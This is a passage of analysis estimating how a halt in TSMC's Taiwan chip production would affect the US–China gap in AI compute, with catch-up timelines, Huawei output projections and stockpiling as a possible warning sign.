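Losing TSMC would also leave existing chips with their current owners. Suppose production in Taiwan stopped when the five largest American owners had 40 million H100-equivalents and China had 4.6 million. If Chinese factories added about 1 million a year, roughly their present output, China would need about 35 years to catch up. The actual path would differ because chips wear out long before then, and Samsung and Intel would replace some of TSMC's production. But for the next few years, losing Taiwan's production would stop the gap from widening without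 narrowing it much.

If neither side could add chips, China's lag could get longer at first. A tenfold gap in compute now amounts to a lag of about 11 months because American compute is growing so quickly. Without new chips, only better methods would raise capability. If they raised it 2.5-fold a year, China would need two and a half years to reach the level the United States had when the supply stopped.

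A loss of Taiwan after 2030 could help China much more than an earlier one if Chinese factories can by then produce AI chips in large numbers. In Epoch AI's most favourable case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, Chinese factories could make up a shortfall of 35 million in two or three years if American supply had stopped. The wait would be longer than that because American companies would by then own far more than 40 million. Beijing therefore has a reason to build up its chip production first.

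Heavy stockpiling of foreign memory, chemicals and machine parts would be one sign that China was preparing for a break in supply. It would not prove that China was planning an attack. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory in 2024 simply because they expected new American controls.
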